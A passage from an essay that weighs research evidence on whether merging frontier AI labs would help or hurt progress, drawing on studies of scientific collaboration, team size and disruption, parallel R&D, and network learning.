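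That benefit is still likely to be limited. Suppose a merger gave every researcher one new collaborator, and that gaining a collaborator raises output by as much as losing one lowers it. On the estimates above, output would rise by 5% to about 17%. That would make up for the time lost to light coordination, but not for the loss of a third of everyone's time. In practice, though, most researchers would not find such a collaborator. Only people working on closely related problems seem to benefit much, and most of the 2,000 new colleagues would be working on something else.

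### When strong researchers arrive

Losing a colleague may not simply have the opposite effect of gaining one. A scientist who loses a partner also loses shared projects and years of mutual understanding, which a newcomer does not immediately bring. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied the arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States.

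Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation from the West for decades. The authorities opened the letters they sent abroad, and they needed special permission to publish in foreign journals, so they developed different specialties from Western mathematicians. In the late 1980s they published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers in statistics for every American one. After 1992 more than 1,000 of them emigrated, and 336 settled in the United States. Those who settled there had published an average of 17.8 papers each between 1978 and 1991, compared with 6.7 for the Americans in the study, so on the whole they were stronger than the people they joined.

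The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in America resembles a merger between labs with different secrets, and at first the Americans were delighted. "It's been fantastic," Persi Diaconis of Harvard told the *New York Times* in 1990. Borjas and Doran later compared 29,392 American mathematicians by how closely their earlier work matched Soviet specialties. The arrival reduced the output of those with complete overlap by 0.13 papers a year, relative to those with none. Over 17 years that is 2.2 papers, about a third of what an average American mathematician published in the period. Americans whose work overlapped most also became less likely to write a highly influential paper. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the shortfall, and total output did not rise much.

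Competition for a limited number of places seems to explain the result. The number of research jobs barely grew, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary (2012), so American mathematicians moved to weaker institutions or stopped publishing. Journals also have limited space. A merger of three labs differs because each brings its own budget. But the merged lab would have only one chief scientist and perhaps one flagship training run, instead of three of each, and researchers who lost access to those could become less productive even with talented new colleagues. Competition for experiment compute would be even stronger if the labs pooled their staff but not their chips.

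Counting papers probably understates how useful the Soviet influx was. If journals print about the same number of articles every year, better mathematics will push out worse mathematics without changing the total. Likewise, an AI lab that replaced its weaker projects with stronger ones would make progress with the same number of projects.

*Cognitive Mobility*, a study of the same episode, found that American mathematicians also moved out of the fields that received many Soviet mathematicians, which implies that diminishing returns in those fields outweighed whatever people learned from the newcomers. A merged lab could benefit from such moves by deliberately shifting people from crowded problems to neglected ones. Without such planning, researchers might leave a topic they were doing well at because a more famous colleague had arrived.

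The best evidence for concentration comes from patents. Enrico Moretti's *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021) followed American inventors from 1971 to 2007 and compared their output with the number of inventors in the same field and city. Inventors who moved to a larger cluster produced more patents, and the increase began only after the move. Doubling the size of the cluster raised an inventor's output by about 5%, which implies that tripling it would raise output by about 8%.

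Moretti also examined the decline of Kodak in Rochester, New York, which halved the city's high-tech cluster after 1996. Inventors there who worked outside photography for other companies became about 21% less productive relative to inventors elsewhere. His general estimate would predict a fall of less than 5%. The collapse of a city's main employer does other damage too, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to how much inventors gain from one another.

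The inventors Moretti studied benefited from being in the same city as others in their field, whether or not they had the same employer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and much of Google's AI staff already work in or near San Francisco. Their researchers can meet socially and change jobs without moving, and the labs can hire from the same pool, so a merger would add little to these benefits. It would let researchers from different labs discuss confidential work, but Moretti's data do not isolate the effect of doing so.

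His findings and Waldinger's need not conflict. A cluster gives inventors specialized suppliers and a wide choice of employers as well as good colleagues, and a German professor in 1930 depended on few of these. Both sets of results suggest that the effect of simply having many excellent people nearby falls far short of doubling a researcher's output.

### Too much talent

Putting the best people together could also be harmful if they compete to lead. Roderick Swaab and colleagues (2014), in *The Too-Much-Talent Effect*, looked for this in sport, where talent and results are easy to measure. Basketball and football teams did better as their share of top players rose, up to a point, after which more stars made them worse. Baseball teams, whose players depend less on one another, showed no such decline. Basketball teams with very many stars also did worse on signs of coordination such as assists.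 Swaab and colleagues suggested that the stars were competing for status instead of cooperating.

In *Never Too Much* (2021), Bartosz Gula and colleagues reanalyzed the basketball data and found that extra talent helped less and less but never hurt. The disagreement is partly about statistics. Swaab and colleagues had fitted a parabola, which must eventually turn downward if it rises and gradually flattens. In an invented example, teams with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% stars score 0, 60, 90, 100 and 100. The scores never fall, but the best-fitting parabola drops from 104 at 75% stars to 98 at 100%.

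Even if Gula and colleagues are right, the last few stars a team adds bring little benefit, and a second team could have made better use of them. Unlike a basketball team, a lab can also give its stars separate projects, so that they need each other less. The status problem would be most serious on a flagship model, where hundreds of people contribute to one product and someone has to decide whose method to use.

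### Meta's hiring in 2025

Meta tried to bring top researchers together without merging with another frontier lab. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple, reportedly offering some of them pay packages worth $100 million or more. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, became the unit's chief scientist.

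Two of the recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. In November Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who had founded Meta's older research lab, announced that he was leaving to start a company. By late 2026 the hiring had not put Meta ahead of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had the strongest public models.

This is a disappointing return for anyone who believes that a few dozen star researchers largely determine how good a lab's models are. OpenAI lost several well-known researchers to Meta and remained among the leaders, so its success evidently did not depend on them. The code, data and working habits of the colleagues who stayed may have mattered more, or others may have been able to take over the work of those who left.

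But nobody knows where Meta would have been without the recruits. It was already behind when it hired them, having released the disappointing Llama 4 models that April. It also changed its managers, organization and spending on chips around the same time, so even a dramatic success would have been hard to credit to the new researchers. Rankings of finished models are also an imperfect measure, since they depend on computing power and product decisions as well as the pace of research.

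The period was also short. Azoulay and colleagues needed three or four years of data to see the effect of losing a star clearly, and a research group may take as long to benefit from gaining one. Hiring also brings together different people than a merger does. Meta recruited people who were willing to leave their teams for a better offer, and most of those teams stayed where they were. In a merger, whole groups could move together and keep working as before, and they would bring their unpublished results and code.

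A better test would follow many moves between labs and compare the pace of research at both the old and new employers before and after each move. It would need to focus on moves with an outside cause, such as a visa problem or a family's relocation, because researchers who can choose tend to join labs that are already doing well.

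## What large and small research teams produce

A merger that puts researchers in larger teams could change the kind of research they do, as well as the amount. James Evans based his advice to fund many small groups on *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019), which examined whether small teams open new directions more often than large ones. Wu, Wang and Evans collected more than 65 million works from 1954 to 2014, but could calculate their main measure for only about 24 million papers, 2.5 million patents and 26,900 software projects.

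### The disruption index

The measure, called the disruption index, looks at what later papers cite. When a paper introduces something really new, people who use the idea tend to cite that paper and stop citing what came before it. When a paper extends earlier work, people go on citing the earlier work alongside it. The formula is

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Here nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, nⱼ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and nₖ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. D ranges from −1, for a paper that only develops earlier work, to 1, for a paper that completely displaces earlier work.

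Suppose a paper describes a new way to train AI models. Ten later papers cite it but none of its references, four cite both it and at least one of its references, and six cite only the references. Its disruption score is (10 − 4)/(10 + 4 + 6), or 0.3, so it is fairly disruptive. If four papers had cited it alone and ten had cited it with a reference, the score would be −0.3.

An important paper can have a low score. In 1995 Wolfgang Ketterle's group made a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted seventy years earlier, from sodium atoms. The work won him a Nobel Prize, but the paper's score is −0.58, in the bottom 3%, because people who cite it nearly always cite Bose, Einstein or other predecessors too. A 1987 paper that founded the theory of self-organized criticality has about as many citations but a score of 0.86, in the top 1%.

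Wu and colleagues also asked 20 scientists to name disruptive and developing papers in their fields. The index ranked a paper named as disruptive above one named as developing about 83% of the time.

### Disruption and team size

Disruption fell with each additional team member. As teams grew from one person to 50, their average rank on the disruption index dropped by 70 percentile points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Among single-author papers, 8.6% were in the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of ten-author papers. But ten-author papers were 50% more likely than average to be among the most cited 5%.

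Wu and colleagues used records for 38 million people to compare papers by the same author. A person's papers were less disruptive when the team was larger, after adjusting for the year and the field. This suggests that the difference between small and large teams isn't only due to more original people preferring small teams.

Small teams also built on older and less popular ideas, while large teams mostly extended recent work that was already well known. Among single-author papers, 7.2% were in the 5% of papers with the oldest references, compared with 1.6% of ten-author papers. The difference in the average age of references was much smaller. For papers from 2010, the average age was proportional to team size to the power of −0.07, so a ten-person team's references were about 15% younger than a single author's.

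Papers on recent, popular topics are read quickly. Papers by one or two authors more often went unnoticed for years before others built on them, and disruptive papers were more likely than developing ones to be among the least cited. Small teams seem to take more risks, and large teams later develop the ideas that succeed. Wu and colleagues identified 2,640 small-team papers that became very influential after a long delay, and found that nearly 660,000 large-team papers eventually cited them.

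The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science. Wu and colleagues point out that their database covers only journals, while researchers in these fields publish mainly at conferences. The database therefore omits much of the research that matters most for AI.

### Objections to the index

The basic pattern is easy to reproduce, and it appears in 48.6 million publications from *SciSciNet*, a public database of scientific papers. Researchers dispute whether it reflects anything more than citation habits.

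If the invented training paper had also cited a famous article that 180 other papers cite, nₖ would rise from 6 to 186 and the score would fall from 0.3 to 0.03, although the paper would be just as original. If three of the ten papers that had cited the training paper but none of its references also cited the famous article, the score would fall to zero. Longer reference lists make both effects more likely.

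Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, note that the average article in *Nature* had seven references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Teams grew over the same decades, so disruption could appear to fall with team size even if neither affected the other. When they adjusted for the number of references and citations in 7.8 million papers, disruption rose very slightly with team size instead of falling. Papers with 25 authors scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than papers with two.

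They also objected to the use of percentiles. Most papers score very close to zero, so a negligible difference in score can produce a large difference in rank. In the 2019 study, for example, review articles averaged −0.0009 and the papers they reviewed averaged 0.0008. These scores differ by less than 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, but they are 31 percentile points apart.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that the reversal occurred because Petersen and colleagues counted citations for only five years. Small teams' papers take longer to attract attention. With the same adjustments but citations counted over ten years or more, larger teams were again less disruptive. The result did not depend on the choice of papers, since the relationship changed direction in the same set of 2005 papers when Lin, Li and Wu extended the period from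 five years to twenty.

Missing data can also distort the score, because a paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that 97% of the papers with a perfect score in one database had no recorded references. When they looked up a random sample of these papers, 93% did have references in the original. They were disputing a different claim, that science as a whole has become less disruptive since the mid-twentieth century. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) replies that nearly 100 studies have found that decline. But the same error could exaggerate the effect of team size if records of older papers, which tend to have fewer authors, are more often incomplete.

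*Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2025) is the most careful attempt to settle the question. Leibel and Bornmann ran 320 versions of the analysis, covering every combination of the choices on which the two sides differed, and used only papers with complete records and at least ten references. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 versions and significantly more disruptive in 38. Leibel and Bornmann then kept the 60 versions they considered defensible, all of which compared papers by the same author, adjusted for citations and counted citations over at least ten years. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 58 of these and significantly more disruptive in none.

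But the effect was very small. On average, a team of seven scored about 5% of a standard deviation below a team of two. The gap between a typical author and one in the top tenth was 30% of a standard deviation, so who wrote a paper mattered about six times as much. Most of these papers came from biology and medicine, and the analysis assumes the index measures disruption properly.

In October 2026, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) again challenged that assumption. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as short as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size. They also proposed a new index that applies the formula to one reference at a time and averages the results. The index rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

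The new index ranked papers that had won Nobel Prizes above ordinary papers 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the original. For computer science papers that had won "test of time" awards, the new index managed 94% and the original 55%, barely better than chance. The original index's poor performance on computer science papers is a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the 2019 result to AI.

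In *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied that the new index measures importance but doesn't distinguish disruption from development. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100. Even if all 100 papers that cite the reference also cite the paper, the score for that pair is (900 − 100)/1,000, or 0.8. Most of a famous paper's references have far fewer citations than it does, so nearly every famous paper gets a high average score. The sodium condensate paper's score rises from −0.55 on the original index to 0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the original index, 106 have positive scores on the new one.

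Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists. Papers by several authors were still more likely than those by single authors to be among the 5% with the lowest scores. This supports one half of the 2019 conclusion, that larger teams do more work that strongly develops existing ideas. It doesn't establish the other half, because larger teams can produce more of the lowest-scoring papers without producing fewer of the highest-scoring ones.

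The two sides also report different results for Nobel Prize-winning papers. Wu and colleagues found that disruptive papers by small teams were almost three times as common among prize-winning papers as among other papers in the same journals. Huang and Xie found that prize-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar papers. Both findings can be true, because a few very large collaborations can raise an average substantially. For example, one paper with 1,000 authors adds about two to the average of 500 papers.

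### Flat and hierarchical teams

Some of the apparent effect of size may come from the way large teams divide authority. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, used 89,575 statements in which scientists reported what each author of a paper had done. Some authors led, by conceiving or designing the study, interpreting the results or writing them up. Others supported them, for example by collecting data or commenting on drafts. A team's lead ratio is the share of its authors who led, so a team of ten with two leaders has a ratio of 0.2.

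Xu and colleagues used these statements to train a model to estimate the ratio for 16.4 million other papers. The estimates are rough, with a correlation of 0.66 between estimated and reported ratios. Flat teams, those with high ratios, combined ideas in more unusual ways and produced more disruptive papers. Their papers had fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. Hierarchical teams helped their leaders publish more, while their supporting members published less. The differences remained when the researchers compared the same person's work in flat and hierarchical teams of the same size.

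Xu and colleagues say the cause remains unclear. A flat team may encourage people to question the plan, but a project may also be flat because it is new and has no obvious leader yet. They measured disruption with the original index, so the objections to that index also apply to their results.

If flatness helps, the choice of who leads after a merger matters more than the headcount. Suppose three labs each have a team of six working on the same problem, with three people sharing the lead in each team. If the teams combine into one of 18 with four leaders, the lead ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.22 and five former leaders become supporters. *Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021) suggests that a lower lead ratio does the most harm when the members are experienced. In computer science and three of the four other fields it covers, hierarchical teams had fewer citations than flat ones when their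 members were more senior.

A merger could also make some teams more original by mixing people who would not otherwise have met. *Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation* (2026) reports that teams are more disruptive when their members come from separate research communities, and that the effect is stronger in larger teams. It estimates that larger teams are no less disruptive than smaller ones when their diversity is about 1.8 standard deviations or more above average. Few teams are that diverse, and researchers from rival AI labs may not add much diversity if they all belong to the same community.

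New teams may have another advantage. According to *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (2025), larger teams contain more people who have not worked together before, which offsets part of their lower disruption. Distance between members accounts for about 29% of the overall link between size and lower disruption. A merged lab might avoid that part of the problem if everyone worked in one place, but not if its offices were on two continents.

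### How many people AI results needed

Author lists give a rough idea of how many people different kinds of AI research require. Several of the field's basic methods came from very small groups. Two people wrote the 2014 paper on Adam, for years the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters during training. Three built AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. Four developed residual networks, which made it practical to train networks with many more layers.

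The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has eight authors. They trained their largest version in three and a half days on one machine with eight chips. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, published three years later, has 31 authors. It used almost the same design and showed the effect of making the model far larger.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a family of its models, has 3,295 authors, as Edwards (2025) noted in *Google hides secret message in name list of 3,295 AI researchers*.

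| Work | Year | People named | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2014 | 2 | Training method |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3 | Image-recognition system |
| Residual networks | 2015 | 4 | Network design |
| Transformer | 2017 | 8 | Network design |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 31 | Much larger model |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | 3,295 | Family of finished models |

In these examples, a handful of people could invent a method and test it on a small model. Building a finished model takes many more, because a company also has to prepare the data, keep thousands of chips running, test for safety and make the result work in its products. This fits the idea that large teams develop what small teams introduce. But I could have chosen other famous papers, and the table leaves out thousands of forgotten small-team papers.

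Author lists also follow different customs. A company may credit everyone who worked on a product, while a short list can leave out much of the help a team received. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* credits a three-person team with two months of work. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* names the three as Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, and says they used a general-purpose reasoning model. Wei thanked "the many giants whose shoulders we stood on" in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced.

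Three people outside a frontier lab would not have had the earlier models or the chips used for the Olympiad result. The result shows that a small team can do original work inside a large organization, though it may need the organization's resources to do so.

### Small teams inside a merged lab

Teams of one to ten people wrote 98% of the papers in the 2019 study, so the study gives no reason to expect a merged lab to produce less disruptive research if it keeps its small teams unchanged.

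The closest evidence on small teams within big companies comes from patents. Wu and colleagues looked separately at the five companies with the most patents and found that smaller teams generally produced more disruptive patents there too. The comparison does not show whether those small teams would have been more disruptive in a smaller company.

But Wu and colleagues also found that small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams. They suggest that reviewers may prefer safe projects, applicants may propose what they expect reviewers to like, or a funded plan may be hard to abandon. Small teams in a merged lab might face similar pressures when they compete for computing power, though those at OpenAI already do.

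If the merged lab did expand its teams from five people to ten, disruption would fall by about 5% of a standard deviation on Leibel and Bornmann's average estimate, which is too little to matter. The original figures for the most disruptive 5% of papers are more worrying, since ten-author papers reached that group only a sixth as often as single-author papers. A lab that depends on a few exceptional ideas should care more about those rare papers than about the average, but the figures do not adjust for reference lists or for who the authors were.

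Less disruptive research can also produce progress just as quickly. A new method that halves the computing power needed for a given result improves AI about as much as ten successive refinements that each save 7%. Larger teams could therefore speed up progress for a while by developing known methods faster, even if they found fewer new ones. Progress would slow later, when the known methods had little room left for improvement.

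## Whether separate labs find more than one large lab

Small teams in a merged lab can open new directions only if its managers let them pursue different ones. Since the 1950s, economists have studied when it is worthwhile to back several approaches at once, at first for weapons development. Later researchers studied a question relevant to mergers, whether a group finds better answers when its members know less about one another's work.

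### Parallel paths

Richard Nelson was an economist at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended competing projects when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, did not know which approach was best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the whole system's cost. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) goes through the example of a new fighter aircraft from Nelson's better-known 1961 paper.

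Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each design has a 40% chance of proving good, in which case finishing it costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it costs $100 million and takes 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes and finish a good one if there is one.

| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
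| One | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

The second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average, because it cuts the chance of having only poor designs from 60% to 36%. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". Scherer added the option in the last row, in which the Air Force starts another prototype only after the previous one disappoints. This saves about $10 million compared with building three at once, but takes 19 months longer.

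The example supports trying several designs, but this doesn't require several companies. In the example, a single buyer pays for all the prototypes and finishes only one. If three companies each built a prototype and finished their own design, the first aircraft would be ready just as soon, but the total cost would be $270 million instead of $91 million. A merged AI lab that tried three approaches and then dropped two could likewise save a lot of computing power.

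A merged lab might not try three approaches, however. Suppose three labs again take independent approaches, this time with a 30% chance of success each. If the approaches all differ, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The table also covers cases in which the labs sometimes or always choose the same approach, and shows what chance of success a merged lab's approaches would need to match each figure.

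| The separate labs choose | Chance that at least one succeeds | Needed if the merged lab backs one approach | Needed from each if it backs two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always different approaches | 66% | 66% | 41% |
| The same approach half the time | 48% | 48% | 28% |
| Always the same approach | 30% | 30% | 16% |

In the middle row, a merged lab that backs two different approaches does better than the separate labs without improving either approach, because two independent 30% chances give a 51% chance of at least one success. The merged lab therefore needs to keep only some of the separate labs' variety.

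These figures assume that success depends only on the approach, but a lab can also fail at an approach that would have worked. Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being workable, and a lab that tries a workable one succeeds 60% of the time. One lab's chance is still 30%, but three labs trying the same approach now have a 47% chance that at least one succeeds, because one may succeed where the others fail. If a merged lab put all its people on that approach and executed it perfectly, its chance would still be only 50%. It would have to back at least two approaches to beat three labs that each tried a different one.

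Successes also differ greatly in value. Scherer modeled this with a dartboard of 100 squares, each hiding a prize, and ran the experiment 40 times with new prizes each time. The richest square was worth about $335,000 on average, nearly half the average total for a whole board. Sixty darts thrown at random have a 45% chance of hitting the richest square, whether they come from one organization or three. A merged lab that threw all 60 at different squares would have a 60% chance. But if its managers ruled out two thirds of the board without knowing where the best prize was, its chance would be at most about a third. Scherer warned that one organization's trials may be correlated because it favors certain broad approaches.

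### Groups that settle too early

Managers might rule out a good approach because early results looked bad and everyone saw them. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) found in computer simulations that a community of scientists can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results.

In his model, scientists choose between an established method that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They don't know whether the new method is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every scientist makes 1,000 trials of the method they believe is better, then updates that belief using their own results and those of their contacts. They learn only from trials of the new method, so if everyone gives it up, nobody will discover that it was better.

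A thousand trials of the new method produce 501 successes on average, but in about 46% of rounds the number falls below 500 by chance. When everyone sees everyone's results, one unlucky round can lead the whole group to abandon the new method. When scientists sit in a ring and see only their two neighbors' results, some are likely to continue with the new method long enough for its advantage to show. Zollman's 2010 version of the model produced the same benefit by giving the scientists stubborn initial beliefs, which, like the ring, helped by keeping them in disagreement for a while.

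*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran the simulations with other settings and found that the benefit appears only in a narrow range of them. With six scientists, the ring's advantage in reaching the right answer fell to about two percentage points when the new method worked 51% of the time, and to practically nothing at 53%, where fewer than one round in thirty gives a misleading count. In a group of 100, with the original 50.1%, the ring was right every time and the fully connected group 99.1% of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds to agree, compared with 20 for the connected group.

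The benefit remains when there are few researchers, little data per round and nearly equal options. These conditions seem to fit the choice between two designs for a lab's largest training run, since only a few labs can afford such runs and each does very few. They don't seem to fit small experiments, which a lab can repeat hundreds of times. Rosenstock and colleagues would object to drawing even this comparison, because the model's numbers don't correspond to anything measurable in a real research community.

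They also argue that there is always a better remedy than keeping people apart. Researchers can collect more data or keep testing the option they believe is worse. A merged lab could assign a team to do so. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman (2015), sparse groups did better when people rarely tried the option they thought worse, but well-connected groups did better when people tried it often.

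However, a merged lab with one committee ranking its projects is more uniform than even the fully connected group, whose members still make their own choices. If each decision-maker is initially equally likely to favor either method, three independent decision-makers will all pass over the better one an eighth of the time, while a single committee will do so half the time unless it deliberately funds a method it doesn't favor.

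### Copying and helping

David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) simulated a different danger and found that networks that spread solutions quickly did better at first but worse in the long run. Their searchers improve a solution one small change at a time, and copy a contact's solution if it is better than their own. For example, one researcher's training recipe might score 70, with no single change that improves it, while a colleague's scores only 50 but would reach 90 after a few more changes. If the colleague sees the first recipe now, they copy it and both researchers end up at 70. If the colleague sees it a month later, they may already have a recipe that scores 90, which both can then use.

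Experiments with people have produced conflicting results. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for the best solution to a complex problem. Groups whose networks spread information quickly did better, even though this kind of problem should have favored slower networks.

*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) found the opposite with 180 data scientists, who are closer to the staff of an AI lab. They had to choose which variables to include in a statistical model. One problem had 14 variables, which allowed 16,384 possible models. Each of eight trials compared a connected group, whose members could all see the best solutions, with a less connected group, whose members saw only four neighbors' work. After the first round, the connected group's average solution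 was 69% better. After 15 rounds, the less connected group's best solution was better in every trial, by 20% on average. The less connected groups found the best possible model in four trials, and the connected groups never found it.

Both kinds of group explored equally often, but the members of the connected groups had copied the same early leaders, so their later experiments were much alike. The design encouraged this by showing the top scores on a leaderboard and by returning people to their old model whenever a change made it worse, so they could not accept a temporary setback on the way to a better model.

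Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. In their simulations of 100 searchers, networks that spread information slowly performed better when searchers copied the contact with the best score, while fast networks performed better when searchers copied the solution most of their contacts used. Under the second rule, fast networks did better because a decent early solution needed several adopters before it could spread. Mason and Watts's participants do seem to have been influenced by how many neighbors shared a solution.

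Frontier labs probably resemble the groups that copy the leader, because they can see which rival has the best model and have strong commercial reasons to match it. If so, a merger would remove the delay before labs learn a rival's method, which has some value because it gives them time to finish what they were trying.

A merger would also let researchers from different labs look at one another's solutions and help improve them, which they cannot do as rivals. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, compare this kind of help with copying a colleague's solution. They simulated 16 searchers with different skills, so each noticed possible next steps that others missed. When the searchers only copied, the fully connected group's best solution to a complex problem was worse than if all 16 had worked alone. When they mainly helped one another, the fully connected group did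 better than 16 searchers working alone and better than a group arranged in a line.

Researchers at rival labs can copy a released product, but they cannot ask one another why an unpublished experiment failed. Much of the contact that a merger adds is therefore useful, provided it doesn't also push everyone to adopt the same design. Akçakır and colleagues found that a well-connected group did well by collaborating first and copying later. A merged lab could try the same by letting its teams advise one another freely and choosing a common design later.

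That separation may be hard to maintain. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave 16-person groups a complex problem and found that people in tightly knit clusters gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories, even though nobody had told them to agree.

### Fewer rivals and less effort

The discussion so far has left out any effect of group size on how hard people work. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) examines both effort and variety in 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete for money and public ratings. Competitors had 75 minutes to solve three problems. The platform divided them into "rooms" of up to 20 direct competitors and gave many rooms the same problems, so the researchers could compare results on the same task with more or fewer rivals.

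Adding rivals lowered scores throughout the room, presumably because each person had less chance of winning and tried less hard. But more entrants also meant more chances of an exceptional solution. The loss of effort mattered more on problems of one familiar type. It was smaller on problems that combined several fields, such as graph theory and text processing, and there the best score rose as the number of entrants grew.

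An invented example shows why extra labs help more when results are more uncertain. As with management quality, if scores follow a bell curve, the best of five labs is on average about 0.3 standard deviations better than the best of three. Suppose two extra rivals lower every lab's score by five points. If the standard deviation is five points, the extra attempts add less than two points to the best score, so five labs do worse than three. If it is 20 points, the extra attempts add more than six, so five labs do slightly better.

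On this evidence, merging some of the labs would do the least harm to predictable work, such as making known training code faster, and the most harm to the search for a new kind of model. A LessWrong user who asked about AI labs splitting in two, in *Is there an analysis of the common consideration …*, guessed the reverse, that competition speeds up straightforward engineering and slows the discovery of new paradigms. The two views are partly compatible, because TopCoder's programmers could not choose their problems, whereas a lab under pressure from rivals can avoid the uncertain problem and put its people on the model due next quarter.

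Merging all the labs, unlike merging a few, would leave no domestic rival. The economic theory that Boudreau and colleagues tested also predicts that a sole contestant has little reason to try hard, and in some models the ideal number of contestants is two. Foreign competition or researchers' own ambition might still motivate the staff of a merged lab, but TopCoder provides no evidence about contests with one entrant.

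### How different the labs' approaches are

The value of separate labs depends on how often they would pursue the same ideas. Their finished products have much in common. The leading language models are all based on the transformer, and their makers all pre-train them, then train them further on examples and rewards. Rivals soon matched o1 with their own reasoning models, and the two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis overlapped almost completely.

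Labs copy one another's successes, so the relevant comparison is between the bets they make before anyone knows which will work, not between their finished products. Those bets differ to some extent. OpenAI, for example, bet early on reasoning models. Google DeepMind put years of work into AlphaFold, while OpenAI concentrated on general language models. Google also trains its models on chips it designs itself, which can make different methods attractive. Yann LeCun left Meta to work on systems that learn how the physical world behaves, because he doubted that language models would ever reach human-level intelligence.

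Those cases are memorable because they were unusual, and nobody outside the labs can compare their current research plans. The evidence is consistent with labs sharing most of their methods at any given time and differing on a few large bets. If so, the bottom row of the approaches table is probably the closest match for everyday improvements, and a merger would lose little variety in them. The top row may apply to the few bets that matter most.

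Separate labs may also differ less than they should. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft by Tom Cunningham, describes farmers who can see what their neighbors plant but not how well it pays. It makes sense for each farmer to imitate the others, so they all end up growing crops the same way. A farmer who experiments bears the whole loss if the experiment fails, even though the neighbors learn from it too. An AI lab that spends a year on an odd idea is in a similar position if rivals can copy it within months. A merged lab would have more reason to explore because it would keep more of the benefit, but it would also have less competitive pressure to improve.

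Cunningham also distinguishes problems by how well one result predicts others. If the options are unrelated, a searcher can only try more of them. If they follow an underlying pattern, someone who has seen many results can predict the outcome of an untested option. Scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance improves with size, show that part of AI research follows such a pattern. In that part, one lab with the results of three could choose better experiments than any of the three could alone. Where there is no such pattern, pooling results mostly helps researchers avoid repeating experiments.

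### Rival teams under one management

A merged lab could in principle pool results while still funding rival teams. The Manhattan Project is the best-known precedent. According to Scherer, the US authorities initially supported five methods of producing material for the bomb. In May 1942 they expected each method to cost about $100 million. They carried four into production and also developed two bomb designs, both of which worked.

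The apparent ranking of methods for enriching uranium changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the favorites were gaseous diffusion and centrifuges. The authorities canceled the centrifuge plant less than a year later, while electromagnetic separation, which had not been a favorite, helped produce the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. If managers had funded only the two favorites, they would have lacked a method they turned out to need.

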